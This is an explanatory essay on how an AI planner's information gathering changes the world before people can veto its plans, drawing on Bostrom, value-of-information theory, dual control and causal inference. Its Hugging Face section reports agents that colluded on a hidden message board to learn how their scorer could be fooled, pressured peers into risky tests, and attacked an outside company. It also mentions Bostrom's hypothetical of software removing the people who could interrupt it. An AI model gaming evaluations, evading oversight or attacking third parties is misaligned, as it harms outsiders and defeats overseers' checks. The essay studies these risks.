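# Information gathering and experimentation as world-altering side effects of AI planning

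## The order of inquiry, plan and veto

An AI system that drafts plans for people must first gather information. It may read documents, ask people questions, watch how an organisation behaves, run a physical experiment or work through a computer model. Some of these activities barely change the world, but a question can worry the person who hears it, and an experiment on a hospital ward treats real patients. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, a side effect is a change that nobody asked for and that a system causes while pursuing its goal. The side effects of inquiry occur while the system is still working out what to propose.

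A *planner* is an AI system that gathers information, drafts a plan and submits it to people before carrying it out. *Ratification* is the decision by authorised people to let a finished plan go ahead. A *veto* is their refusal of the plan at that point, which stops future steps but does not by itself reverse past ones. This arrangement is appealing because people can look at a plan and turn it down without matching the planner's skill or following its reasoning. But the planner has already gathered its information by the time the plan is finished, so a veto comes too late to prevent whatever effects that had on the world.

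### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The idea of a human check on a machine's plan developed in writing about superintelligence, a hypothetical machine intellect that surpasses humans in general intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) sorted possible systems of this kind into "castes". An *oracle* answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* has an open-ended mandate to act in the world to pursue broad and perhaps very long-range objectives. To deal with a river that floods, an oracle would describe a dam, a genie would build the dam and stop, and a sovereign with a mandate to prevent floods would manage the river for decades.

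The castes overlap. People could make a genie work as an oracle by restricting it to commands of the form "answer this question", and an oracle could give step-by-step instructions that get people to the same result as a genie. Bostrom concludes that the castes differ less in what they make possible than in which safety precautions suit them. An oracle is the easiest to confine because it doesn't need to act physically. He suggests that its builders could also limit it to a preloaded body of information, such as a stored snapshot of the Internet, and a fixed number of computational steps. To remove any incentive to manipulate users into asking easier questions, they could have it answer a single question and terminate, then reset it for the next.

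Using that snapshot is about as close as anyone can come to gathering information without changing the world, because the copy already exists and reading it disturbs nothing outside the machine. But the oracle can't learn anything from outside the copy. An old copy of the Internet will probably not help it find out which taps in a particular hospital carry bacteria this month. Bostrom also doubts whether a rule such as "use only designated resources" would keep its meaning inside a system that revised its basic picture of the world, as chemists did when they dropped phlogiston.

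The word "oracle" restricts a system's output to answers but does not by itself restrict how the system gets its knowledge, so an oracle is not necessarily harmless while it learns. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reproduces an old argument on this point by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety. He said that a system that answers hard questions has to plan how to acquire knowledge. A person who tells you that it is half past seven has first turned their head and looked at a watch, acts so familiar that we hardly notice them. Looking at a watch is harmless because it does not change the time the watch shows.

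### The preview and the Last Judge

Bostrom thinks that being able to stop a genie after it has started work is a largely illusory safety advantage. A "stop" or "undo" command helps only with failures in which the genie still obeys new commands. If carrying out the old command has become its final goal, it will ignore the new one. People would therefore want to see the likely results before the genie acts. Bostrom describes a *genie-with-a-preview*, which automatically shows the user a prediction of the main likely outcomes of a command and asks for confirmation before it proceeds. A sovereign could have the same feature.

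Later in the book, Bostrom returns to this idea, which he calls ratification. Suppose people intend to launch a sovereign. They first build an oracle that only predicts what the sovereign would do. The operator can look at pictures of the predicted future, statistics on how many sentient beings it contains and how well they live, and biographies of a few of its inhabitants. If that future is disastrous, the operator scraps the code and tries something else. Bostrom has some reservations. Factions that would have accepted a fair outcome without seeing it might fight over one they can preview, and people might reject every future that did not fit their present tastes. A preview can also sway the person who looks at it, a problem that belongs with simulation and prediction. On balance, he would use the preview if it were available, but would give the reviewer only a simple veto, usable a few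 times before the whole project is aborted.

The sovereign in that case was to implement a proposal made ten years earlier. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, as far as those wishes agree. A program would have to estimate these wishes and could get them badly wrong, so Yudkowsky considers letting someone look at the predicted outcome before the launch. This "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would return one bit, a 1 or a 0.

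The judge may only approve or refuse, because a judge who could send back amendments would be shaping everyone's future to his or her own views, which Yudkowsky counts as a way of taking over the world. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he writes. Even a refusal steers the future a little if the programmers may then try again with a different design. He calculates that three tries amount to about 1.6 bits of influence, the base-2 logarithm of three. He leaves open whether the theory will require a Last Judge and thinks setting one up safely would be hard. He also expects that something in even a very good future would horrify the judge, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified people from 1800.

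### What the veto reaches

Put in order, the process has four steps.

1. Inquiry: the planner learns about the problem.
2. Plan: it drafts a proposal and perhaps predicts the outcome.
3. Ratification: authorised people approve the proposal or veto it.
4. Execution: if they approve, the planner carries the proposal out.

A veto prevents execution. It cannot prevent the inquiry, which is over.

Three possible histories show a consequence of this order. In history A, nobody consults the planner. In history B, the planner makes its inquiry and drafts a plan, but people veto it. In history C, the planner makes the same inquiry, people approve the plan, and the planner executes it. The judge at ratification can choose only between B and C, because the inquiry has already happened. If the inquiry changed nothing that anyone cares about, B is practically identical to A, and a veto leaves things as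 they would have been without the planner. If it did change something, that change is present in both B and C, so a sensible judge will leave it out of the decision, just as a sensible investor ignores money already spent. The judge could still refuse a good plan to discourage reckless inquiries in future, but that would mean losing the plan's benefits.

Yudkowsky writes that at any point before the launch one can say "No," and that "humanity will be no worse off than before." The claim holds only if B is at least as good as A, which is not obvious in his own proposal. He says the AI might use a complete readout of a person's brain state to work out what that person would want. If it needed one for everybody, the Last Judge's refusal would come after billions of readouts, and deleting the files would not change the fact that a machine had read everyone's mind. But he leaves the amount of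 data open. An approximate model of each mind might be enough, and he wonders whether very crude modelling from a tiny base of information would predict some of the answer. His claim is far more plausible on that version. Whether it holds therefore depends on how the AI learns, which the off switch does not affect.

A defender could answer that both writers were worried about the end of humanity, and that a loss of privacy is minor by comparison. The claim "no worse off" may be close enough to true if it is only about catastrophe. But Bostrom describes a case in which the catastrophe happens during the inquiry. Powerful software given a formal criterion of success may begin by planning its own search, including which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources. A strong enough search might find a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and eliminating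 the people who could interrupt it. All of this would happen before the software had a solution to report, so a reviewer waiting for the finished plan would have nothing to veto.

That scenario is hypothetical, and it requires a system with far more reach than its task calls for. But the mixing of search and action it depends on is ordinary. Bostrom recounts experiments in which a program searched for electronic circuits and tested each candidate by physically setting it up on a reconfigurable board, so the search itself involved acting on the world. In one experiment, the task was to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a capacitor, a part that seemed indispensable. The successful circuit used the board's tracks as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby personal computers. Nobody was harmed, but the circuit relied on equipment that the researchers had not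 thought of as part of the experiment.

Repeated vetoes can make matters worse by prompting more experiments. Bostrom's limit on the number of vetoes and Yudkowsky's three tries both restrict how far the people in charge can steer, but not what the system does to learn between attempts. If every new draft requires new experiments, the system may have run three rounds of them by the time it produces an excellent third plan.

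People could be involved earlier, but both of the obvious ways to do this leave a gap. Bostrom notes that a genie could make its changes in stages, with a review at each, but whatever it did to prepare for the first stage would still have escaped review. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, treats the genie as a system that follows orders of limited scope, each achievable with bounded effort and resources. The entry notes that such a system can query its user before and during a task. This helps when the system recognises that something is unclear, but not when a step that would have alarmed the user seems clear to the system.

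### An example: infections in a region's hospitals

Suppose a regional health authority asks a planner for a plan to reduce the number of infections patients catch in hospital. The authority's board will read the finished plan and approve or veto it. Until then, the planner may gather information in any way it finds useful. It could read records such as patients' files, laboratory results and cleaning logs. It could interview patients and staff. It could test how hospitals respond, say by announcing an inspection to half of them and watching which ones change their routines. It could try a new preventive treatment on a few wards. Or it could rely on simulations of how infections spread between wards to forecast what various measures would do.

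*Passive inquiry* is learning about a target in a way that leaves it as it would have been without the inquiry, apart from negligible effects. The target may still change for other reasons during the inquiry. If a patient's infection gets worse overnight while the planner reads the laboratory results, the reading is still passive, because the infection would have got worse anyway.

An *intervention* is an act that sets or changes something in the system studied, whether or not anyone intended the change. A *probe* is an intervention made to see how the target responds. Announcing the inspection is a probe, and so is giving the new treatment to find out whether it works. If an interview about hygiene leads a nurse to wash her hands more often, the interview was an intervention but not a probe, because the planner only meant to ask questions and was not testing her reaction.

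An *irreversible effect* is a change that nobody can undo at any cost the affected people would accept. The last few words carry weight. A region that closes a ward for good could in principle build another, but if its people would never accept the expense, the closure counts as irreversible. (Such effects come in several kinds, which matter once the question is what a veto can still repair.)

An inquiry is passive only in relation to a particular thing. Reading a patient's file does not change the infection, but it may be an intervention in the patient's privacy. One more party now has the diagnosis, and if the patient had reason to keep it private, the reading has done harm that vetoing the programme will not undo. A planner that checked for side effects only on the thing it was studying would pass every file search in the region as harmless. The check has to cover everything the inquiry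 can affect that people have reason to care about.

Calling a side effect "negligible" also involves a judgement. One interview takes ten minutes of a nurse's shift, too little for anyone to miss. But a thousand interviews in a week take more than 160 hours away from patients, and in the worst case some of those hours would have gone into preventing infections.

Suppose that after six months the board reads the programme and vetoes it as too expensive. The hospitals do not adopt it and the region keeps its money. But the patients on the trial wards have had the treatment, and some may be healthier for it. Staff have drawn their own conclusions from the questions they were asked. Hospitals that tightened their routines for an inspection may have kept the new routines or dropped them. The board approved none of these effects, though some are welcome. Which of the planner's ways of learning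 can be kept passive towards everything that matters without giving up too much knowledge? And what can a veto still decide once the learning is over?

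## Why a planner acts in order to learn

A planner could avoid most side effects by using only what people have already written down, but it often has a reason to gather new information. If a fact would change which plan is best, learning it first improves the plan on average, and one can calculate by how much.

### What a fact is worth

The *value of information* is how much better, in expectation, a decision becomes when the decider learns a fact before taking it. Let *a* stand for an act, *e* for a possible result of an inquiry and P(*e*) for the probability of that result. EU is expected utility, the average of how good the outcomes would be, weighted by how likely they are. Then

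value of information = Σₑ P(*e*) · maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) − maxₐ EU(*a*)

The first term describes someone who sees the result and then picks the best act for it, while the second describes someone who has to pick one act without seeing it.

Suppose the hospital planner has drafted an infection programme that is equally likely to gain the region 100 or lose it 60, in whatever units the authority uses to weigh health against money. Doing nothing is worth 0. Adopting the programme without learning more is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 60 = 20, so the planner should recommend it. If the planner could first find out which outcome would occur, it would recommend the programme only in the good case, which is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. The difference is 30, so the planner will give up as much as 30 for a pilot that settles the question.

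Real pilots rarely settle a question completely. If this one is right 80% of the time, the programme is worth 68 after a good result and −28 after a bad one, so the planner drops it if the result is bad. Good results come half the time, so deciding with the pilot is worth 34, which is 14 more than deciding without it. At 62.5% accuracy the pilot's value falls to zero, because a bad result would no longer be a reason to drop the programme, and information that cannot change the decision has no value in this sense.

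The conclusive pilot might involve no loss for the authority but a loss of 40 for outsiders, perhaps because care homes in the next region have to take patients whom the trial wards turn away. Counting everybody, the total with the pilot would be 50 − 40 = 10, which is worse than the 20 from adopting the programme blind. But if the planner's objective covers only the authority's gains and losses, the pilot still looks 30 better than adopting blind, and the planner runs it without any hostility towards the care homes.

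A cautious board can make this worse. If it refuses every untested programme, the planner gets 0 instead of 20 without a pilot, so the value of the pilot rises from 30 to 50. Demanding evidence is sensible, but it gives the planner a stronger reason to run experiments that the board will review only afterwards.

### Free information and Good's theorem

In the formula above, the value of information can never be negative. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. He showed that a rational agent who can make a free observation before choosing never does worse, in expectation, by making it, and does strictly better if different results would call for different acts. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had argued along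 the same lines in 1931.

*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, explains the proof with an analogy. A government can impose one tax regime on the whole United States, or it can choose from the same list of regimes the one that produces the most income in each state. Choosing state by state can't produce less in total, because each state's regime produces at least as much there as the national one would. Possible observations correspond to states, and acts correspond to tax regimes. A planner that looks first can pick the best act for each observation, while one that chooses blind must pick a single act for all of them. Looking first therefore does at least as well on average, though a particular observation can still mislead.

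The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, revises its probabilities by conditionalisation (the standard Bayesian rule), and knows that it will go on doing both. It also assumes that the observation is free and, most importantly, that making it doesn't affect anything on which the success of the available acts depends. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a closely related condition as U(A ∧ S ∧ E) = U(A ∧ S), meaning that act A in state S is worth the same whether or not answer E is true. In one of its counterexamples, you can read a plot summary of a crime novel before choosing between the novel and a biography. Knowing the villain would spoil the novel, so you rationally prefer to choose without the summary.

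Asking people about their behaviour often changes it, which breaks the assumption that gathering information leaves its subject unchanged. If a planner asks night nurses whether they skip steps when they wash their hands, some will stop doing so. The planned hygiene programme then has less to improve, so the planner has changed the value of its own plan by asking.

One could defend the principle by treating such effects as costs. The philosopher Wheeler reports a piece of Bayesian lore according to which the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning, and once that cost is counted, the agent faces an ordinary trade-off. This works well for the novel, where the cost is the lost suspense. It seems the right approach for a planner too, but somebody has to foresee an effect before the planner can count it.

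The theorem's definition of "free" creates a worse problem. Ahmed and Salow point out that it excludes only what the agent considers a cost, so harm to people whom the objective leaves out counts as free. A planner with an incomplete objective could follow Good's advice exactly and still run every pilot whose only drawback is harm to those people.

Ahmed and Salow also give a counterexample in which looking uses no resources and has no side effects. A clock without markings has a hand that can stand at any of 60 positions, and you can tell where it points only to within one position either way. If it stands at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so your evidence favours "even" exactly when the truth is odd, and someone who bets on odd or even does better without looking. They acknowledge that epistemologists dispute whether evidence works like this. For planners,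 I expect overlooked resource use and side effects to matter far more often than this kind of imprecise evidence.

### When the looking stops

Bostrom similarly argues that even a modest, finite goal can lead to endless inquiry. A system whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips would still not be certain it had succeeded after making them, because a sensible Bayesian agent never assigns zero probability to having miscounted. If nothing in its goal counts against further checking, it has a reason to count again, then to build better instruments, then to gather more computers to think about how it might still be wrong.

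One reply is to bound the goal further by asking only for, say, a 95% chance of success. Bostrom answers that this permits the system to stop without requiring it to. A plan that begins with seizing vast resources also meets the 95% standard, and it may be the first adequate plan the system finds. This is logically valid, but it gives no reason to think the system would find such a plan first.

The better reply is that checking uses resources. Suppose success is worth 100, the chance of failure starts at 50%, and each round of checking and repair halves it. The first round gains 25, the twelfth about 0.012, and the thirteenth about 0.006. If the system's objective subtracts 0.01 for each round, the system stops after twelve. With no penalty, it never stops. So Bostrom's argument holds only for systems that have no penalty for checking. But the penalty has to be in the system's own objective,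 and if the thirteenth round is a small burden on the system and a large one on its neighbours, the calculation goes wrong in the same way as with the care homes.

### Choosing where to look

A planner that can choose its questions may need to ask far fewer. In *active learning*, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm chooses which examples to get answers for. The standard illustration is finding a threshold on a line. Suppose a disinfectant can have any strength from 0 to 1, it fails below some unknown threshold and works above it, and the planner must locate that threshold to within ε.

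If the planner gets results for strengths picked at random, the threshold lies somewhere between the strongest failure and the weakest success. With *n* results that gap is on the order of 1/*n*, so the planner needs on the order of 1/ε results to locate the threshold to within ε. If it can choose which strengths to test, it tests the middle of the range, discards the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeats. Each test halves the gap, so about log₂(1/ε) tests are enough. At ε = 0.001, the planner needs roughly 1,000 random results or 10 chosen ones.

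The reduction in tests depends on the problem's structure. If the disinfectant worked only within a narrow band of width ε, somewhere on the line, even a planner that chose its tests might need on the order of 1/ε tests to see one success. The planner also has to repeat tests when results are unreliable.

For side effects, the comparison depends on where the results come from. A thousand random results may already sit in the cleaning logs of hospitals that used various strengths for their own reasons, and reading them changes nothing on the wards. The ten chosen tests are ten probes, because somebody has to set the strength each time. If the logs don't exist and every result requires a trial, ten trials are plainly better than a thousand. (Some facts, besides, no amount of watching reveals.)

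The quickest search may also do more harm. Suppose the planner wants to find the highest safe dose of a drug instead. Halving starts at half the maximum dose, which could be far too much, and if the safe limit is equally likely to lie anywhere, about five of the ten tests will exceed it. Raising the dose from zero in steps of 0.001 could take a thousand tests, but only one would exceed the limit, and by no more than 0.001. A planner that only minimizes the number of tests will choose halving.

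### Steering and probing with one action

So far, learning and acting have been separate steps. The Soviet control engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied the case where they are the same step, in papers on *dual control* published from 1960. His controller has to regulate a system whose workings are only partly known. Each input pushes the system towards the target, and the response also shows how the system works.

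Suppose a hospital adds a chemical to its water to reduce bacteria. An input *u* reduces bacteria by *y* = *bu* plus random noise. The controller's target for *y* is 10, but *b* is unknown, with a best estimate of 1 and a variance of 1. If *b* were known to be 1, the controller would set *u* to 10. Minimising the expected squared error under uncertainty instead gives *u* = 10 × 1/(1² + 1) = 5, because uncertainty about *b* adds more error when the input is larger. But the information that an input yields about *b* grows with *u*², so halving the input cuts the information to a quarter. Using a smaller input because *b* is uncertain may therefore prolong that uncertainty.

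A dual controller will usually choose a dose somewhat above 5 today, accepting a worse result now for better control later. Computing the ideal compromise is intractable except in simple cases, because the controller has to consider everything it might learn at each future step. The patients drink water with a dose that the controller chose partly to measure its effect. Searching the records for a separate test would not reveal the experiment, because the same dose serves for both control and measurement.

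A driver's attention is as hidden from a self-driving car as *b* is from the controller, and a car can probe it. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a simulated car that does so. It keeps a probability that the driver next to it is attentive rather than distracted. Whenever the driver does something, it multiplies the probability of each type by how likely that type was to act that way, then rescales so that the two sum to one. Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty: one bit at 50:50, about 0.47 bits at 90:10. The car's reward at each step is

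(entropy before − entropy after) + λ × (ordinary driving reward)

where λ, which the researchers set by experiment, fixes how much normal driving matters against learning. To predict reactions, the car treats people as maximising rewards of their own. The researchers estimated these from demonstrations in a driving simulator, then made a "distracted" version by giving less weight to avoiding collisions. The car searches for movements to which the two types would react differently.

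The planner produced manoeuvres that engineers would normally have to write by hand. On a highway, the car nudged into the human driver's lane or braked in front of her, and at an intersection it inched forward. A passive car, used for comparison, focused on avoiding collisions and updated its estimate from whatever it happened to observe.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove against both cars in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, paying attention to the road in some runs and playing a phone game in others. The active car put more probability than the passive one on the correct answer for both attentive and distracted drivers. The average probability of "attentive" was .66 for attentive drivers and .34 for distracted ones, but these figures combine the two cars, so they don't measure what probing adds. All the differences between conditions were statistically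 significant (p < .0001), but eight young drivers in a simulator are a narrow basis for conclusions about real roads.

When the driver seemed distracted, the car moderated its probes by returning to its lane, braking less, or backing away from the intersection. Still, to find out whether a driver was distracted, it made a move that is most dangerous to distracted drivers. Sadigh and colleagues say that safe exploration will be crucial and that they have not tested whether people accept being probed. They also assume that attention and driving style stay fixed during the encounter, but concede that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when the car probes her. The probe would then change the driving style it was meant to measure, and Good's assumption would fail.

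Probing someone is also hard to distinguish from influencing them. In a companion paper, *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had a car plan its movements to change what drivers do, for instance by backing up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. This car and the probing car both predict how a person will react and choose their movements accordingly, and only their rewards differ. A driver who sees a car edge towards her cannot tell whether it is gathering information or trying to merge. The distinction is even harder to draw for newer vehicles that can also ask questions and explain themselves. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) argues that these abilities make the vehicle an active participant in shaping the behaviour it observes, so earlier findings about attention apply only relative to how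 the vehicle elicited its observations.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI seriously harmed outsiders, largely to find something out. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated on OpenAI's premises and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

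OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. An estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way, which was unintended. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 came to share an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

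Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a way to obtain flags without solving their tasks. They didn't simply submit them, because they had read the paper on the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. How the scorer worked became the most valuable fact on the board because it could help hundreds of agents at once. The agents hoped to find clues in data at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues judge that learning how the scorer worked seemed to be the main motive for the attack, more than finding legitimate solutions.

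As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. They were attacking another company to learn about an obstacle that didn't exist. An agent estimates the value of information from its own beliefs, so a false belief can make a useless fact seem valuable.

Some agents also risked their own runs. A run ended when its agent submitted an answer, so an agent working alone could learn nothing about the scoring from its own submission, but the board let other agents benefit. Agents volunteered for experiments that might ruin their chance of success, especially if they had little budget left or thought they had already spoiled their task, and other agents recruited and pressed them to do so. One announced a risky test and never reported back, and the others warned against repeating it. Another called its step "irreversible"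 and tried to delay, then apparently went ahead after a peer argued that the result would save hundreds.

Risks to their own tasks could deter the agents. One agent dropped an experiment after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and that the risk to its own task was perhaps more than 20%. The harm to Hugging Face did not deter them. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, yet over 90% of the 533 active on the board during that phase joined in. This closely resembles the pilot that costs outsiders 40, except that these agents had noticed the outsiders. Activity fell partly because the attack yielded little that was relevant to tricking the scorer, and partly because many runs ended at once.

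The finding about motive should be treated with some caution. The investigators had six days on site and focused on July 7 to 13. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, and they could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. Because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. It made errors that they missed for some time, and they cannot rule out that it misled them or described the agents' reasoning too charitably. Agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the faked entries the investigators found were small tests.

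OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from the company. Wijk and colleagues add that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

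The setting was also unusual. Impossible tasks pushed the agents to look for ways to cheat, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. The incident therefore can't show how often a planner with an achievable task would go that far to learn a fact, though agents have overstepped their limits even while fetching public data.

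## What can be learned by observation alone

A plan proposes a change, but the records a planner can read usually come from a time when nobody was making that change. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes its subject as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and points out that it needs assumptions beyond those for studying associations. A planner that wants to avoid experiments therefore has to rely on assumptions, some of which are hard to check.

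### Seeing and doing

Suppose hospital wards that use more antibiotics also have more infections. Antibiotics can cause infections by killing harmless gut bacteria, which leaves room for harmful ones. Infections also lead doctors to prescribe antibiotics. A plan to cut prescriptions will help if the antibiotics are causing the infections, but it will leave sick patients untreated if the infections are causing the prescriptions.

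Let X be a ward's antibiotic use and Y its infection rate, both rescaled to follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). U₁ and U₂ are independent outside influences that also follow this distribution.

- Model A, antibiotics cause infections: X = U₁ and Y = 0.8X + 0.6U₂
- Model B, infections cause antibiotic use: Y = U₁ and X = 0.8Y + 0.6U₂

Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, both variables have variance 1 in both models, and their correlation is 0.8 in both. A normal distribution has no other features, so the two models produce exactly the same data. If a planner picks out wards where X happens to be 1, it will find an average Y of 0.8 whichever model is true.

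Now suppose somebody sets X to 1 on every ward. Whatever used to determine X no longer does, so we replace the equation for X with X = 1. In model A, Y becomes 0.8 + 0.6U₂, which averages 0.8. In model B, the equation for Y doesn't contain X, so Y still averages 0. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, writes this replacement as do(X = x). P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where we see x, and P(y | do(x)) is its probability when we make x happen. The standard illustration, which appears in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013), is a garden sprinkler. If you see that it is on, you can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but you can't infer either if you turned it on yourself.

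A hidden common cause could also produce the whole correlation of 0.8, even if neither variable affected the other. For example, frail patients might need more antibiotics and also catch more infections. If the hidden cause can have any strength, the data are compatible with any linear effect of X on Y, including a negative one.

### Diagrams that observation cannot tell apart

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, with no loops. Each diagram implies that certain variables are statistically independent, either outright or given the values of others. A *Markov equivalence class* is a set of diagrams that imply exactly the same independences. Data on independences can narrow the possibilities down to one class but cannot distinguish between the diagrams in it.

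With three variables, the chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply that X and Z are independent once we hold Y fixed, so they form one class. The collider X → Y ← Z belongs to a different class. Suppose contaminated taps and urinary catheters both cause infections, and that exposure to one is unrelated to exposure to the other across all patients. Among infected patients, those without a catheter are more likely to have used a contaminated tap. No chain or fork produces this pattern, so the planner can infer from observation alone that both arrows point to infection.

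Three variables allow 25 diagrams, which fall into 11 classes. The diagram with no arrows and the three colliders are each the only member of their class. For the other 21 diagrams, observation cannot determine the direction of at least one arrow, even with unlimited data and no hidden causes.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved a much more general result. They sort questions into three layers: seeing, doing and imagining. "How common are infections among treated patients?" is a question about seeing, and "How common would they be if we treated everyone?" is about doing. Whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with treatment is a question about imagining. In one of their invented examples, physicians give a drug to the patients who can benefit from it, and about 90% of the untreated survivors would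 have died if they had received it. No experiment can measure that figure directly, because no patient can both receive the drug and go without it.

The *causal hierarchy theorem* of Bareinboim and colleagues states that data from a lower layer of the hierarchy almost never answer every question at a higher one. If a causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that they do is zero. For the step from seeing to doing, there are no exceptions, because every model has a rival that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. When the observed variables depend on one another, Bareinboim and colleagues can build the rival by letting one hidden factor determine all of them. Intervening on one variable then changes none of the others, although the observations stay the same.

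More data doesn't help. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick et al., 2026) demonstrated this with image classifiers. Each image contained three handwritten digits, and the ink's hue varied with the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from labels based on its shape 26% of the time. The unedited new images could not expose the problem because hue varied with the digit in those too.

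The researchers' method runs only interventions for which the remaining explanations predict different results, and stops when no intervention within a set limit can separate them. It took an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was responding to. The result is guaranteed only if the true explanation is on the original list. When a network bypassed a unit that all the listed explanations relied on, some guarantees failed without warning, and 20 random checks detected 69% of these failures. A planner that compares only the explanations it has thought of could likewise draw a wrong conclusion about a hospital without warning.

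### How many experiments are enough

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments needed to settle the arrows that observation leaves open among N variables. An experiment here means randomising some variables, which cuts every arrow into them, and observing the rest. Randomising exactly one variable in a pair shows whether it directly influences the other. If neither is randomised, the experiment shows whether an arrow connects them but may not show its direction. If both are randomised, it shows nothing about the pair.

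With eight variables, the planner could randomise variables 1 to 4, then 1, 2, 5 and 6, then 1, 3, 5 and 7. Every pair is then split at least once, with one variable randomised and the other not. But variable 1 is randomised every time, so the planner still cannot tell whether some variables influence it. A fourth "experiment", in which the planner only observes, settles that. In general, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are sufficient, and in the worst case they are necessary. If the planner can randomise only one variable at a time, it needs N − 1 experiments, which for 1,024 variables means 1,023 instead of 11.

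A design with fewer experiments can cause more disturbances. In the eight-variable design, each of the three real experiments randomises four variables, for a total of 12 disturbances, while the one-at-a-time design makes only seven. For 1,024 variables the figures are 5,120 and 1,023. Fewer experiments are better if the main harm comes from stopping normal work to run each one, but the one-at-a-time design is better if the harm comes from each change the planner makes. Limiting how many variables the planner may randomise at once leads to an intermediate number of experiments. With a limit of four out of 16 variables, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives seven experiments, compared with five without the limit and 15 when variables are randomised one at a time.

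These results assume that no hidden variable influences two of the measured ones, that there is no feedback, and that case selection does not distort the data. They also assume that the data reveal every independence perfectly, so they give the number of experiments but not the number of patients each would need. A hospital violates all of these assumptions. Frailty is often unrecorded, infections and antibiotic use drive each other, and laboratories test only the patients whom doctors suspect of having an infection. However, the results describe the worst case, in which every variable is connected to every other, and prior knowledge or a sparser diagram can reduce the number of experiments needed. For systems with hidden causes, Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N single-variable experiments, or 2 log₂(N) multi-variable ones, would be enough.

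### The price of a fixed policy

Many plans involve a sequence of decisions, each of which affects what can happen next. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much data such plans need when nobody may adjust the data collection along the way. "Passive" has an unusual meaning here. Somebody still acts on the system, but follows a policy fixed in advance, for instance so that stakeholders can approve it. The number of episodes needed is at least on the order of

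A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ) / ε²

where A is the number of actions available in each situation, S the number of possible situations and H the number of steps in an episode. The learner has to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best, with a probability of failure of at most δ.

For a ten-step treatment protocol with four options at each step and 11 possible patient states, the first factor in the bound is 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the other factors multiply this by about 300, so the bound is about 314 million episodes, up to the theorem's unspecified constant. Adding both a step and a state would multiply the bound by four.

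The proof uses a problem like a combination lock. Suppose a patient recovers only if doctors choose the right one of four options at each of ten steps. Random choices produce the full sequence about once in a million patients, and they provide information about the tenth step only when the first nine choices happen to be right. A planner that could adapt would find the right first option, keep using it and vary the second. If each patient's condition showed at once whether the last choice was right, the planner would need about 40 patients to find the full sequence.

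Xiao and colleagues prove that starting from a good policy, such as the practice of experienced doctors, does not avoid this problem in the worst case, even if that policy is already close to the best. The most informative fixed policy chooses actions uniformly at random, but no hospital would choose treatments that way. If the planner cares about average results over an unlimited period, no finite amount of passively collected data is enough.

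But the exponent is the smaller of S − 1 and H, so the problem is manageable if either is small. For a single decision among four treatments, the exponent is 1 and the first factor is only 4. The bound also describes the hardest problems, and few medical protocols are as unforgiving as a combination lock. I think the bound is a reason to distrust old records about long sequences that doctors have rarely tried, but a much weaker reason to distrust them about a single common choice.

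### When records are enough

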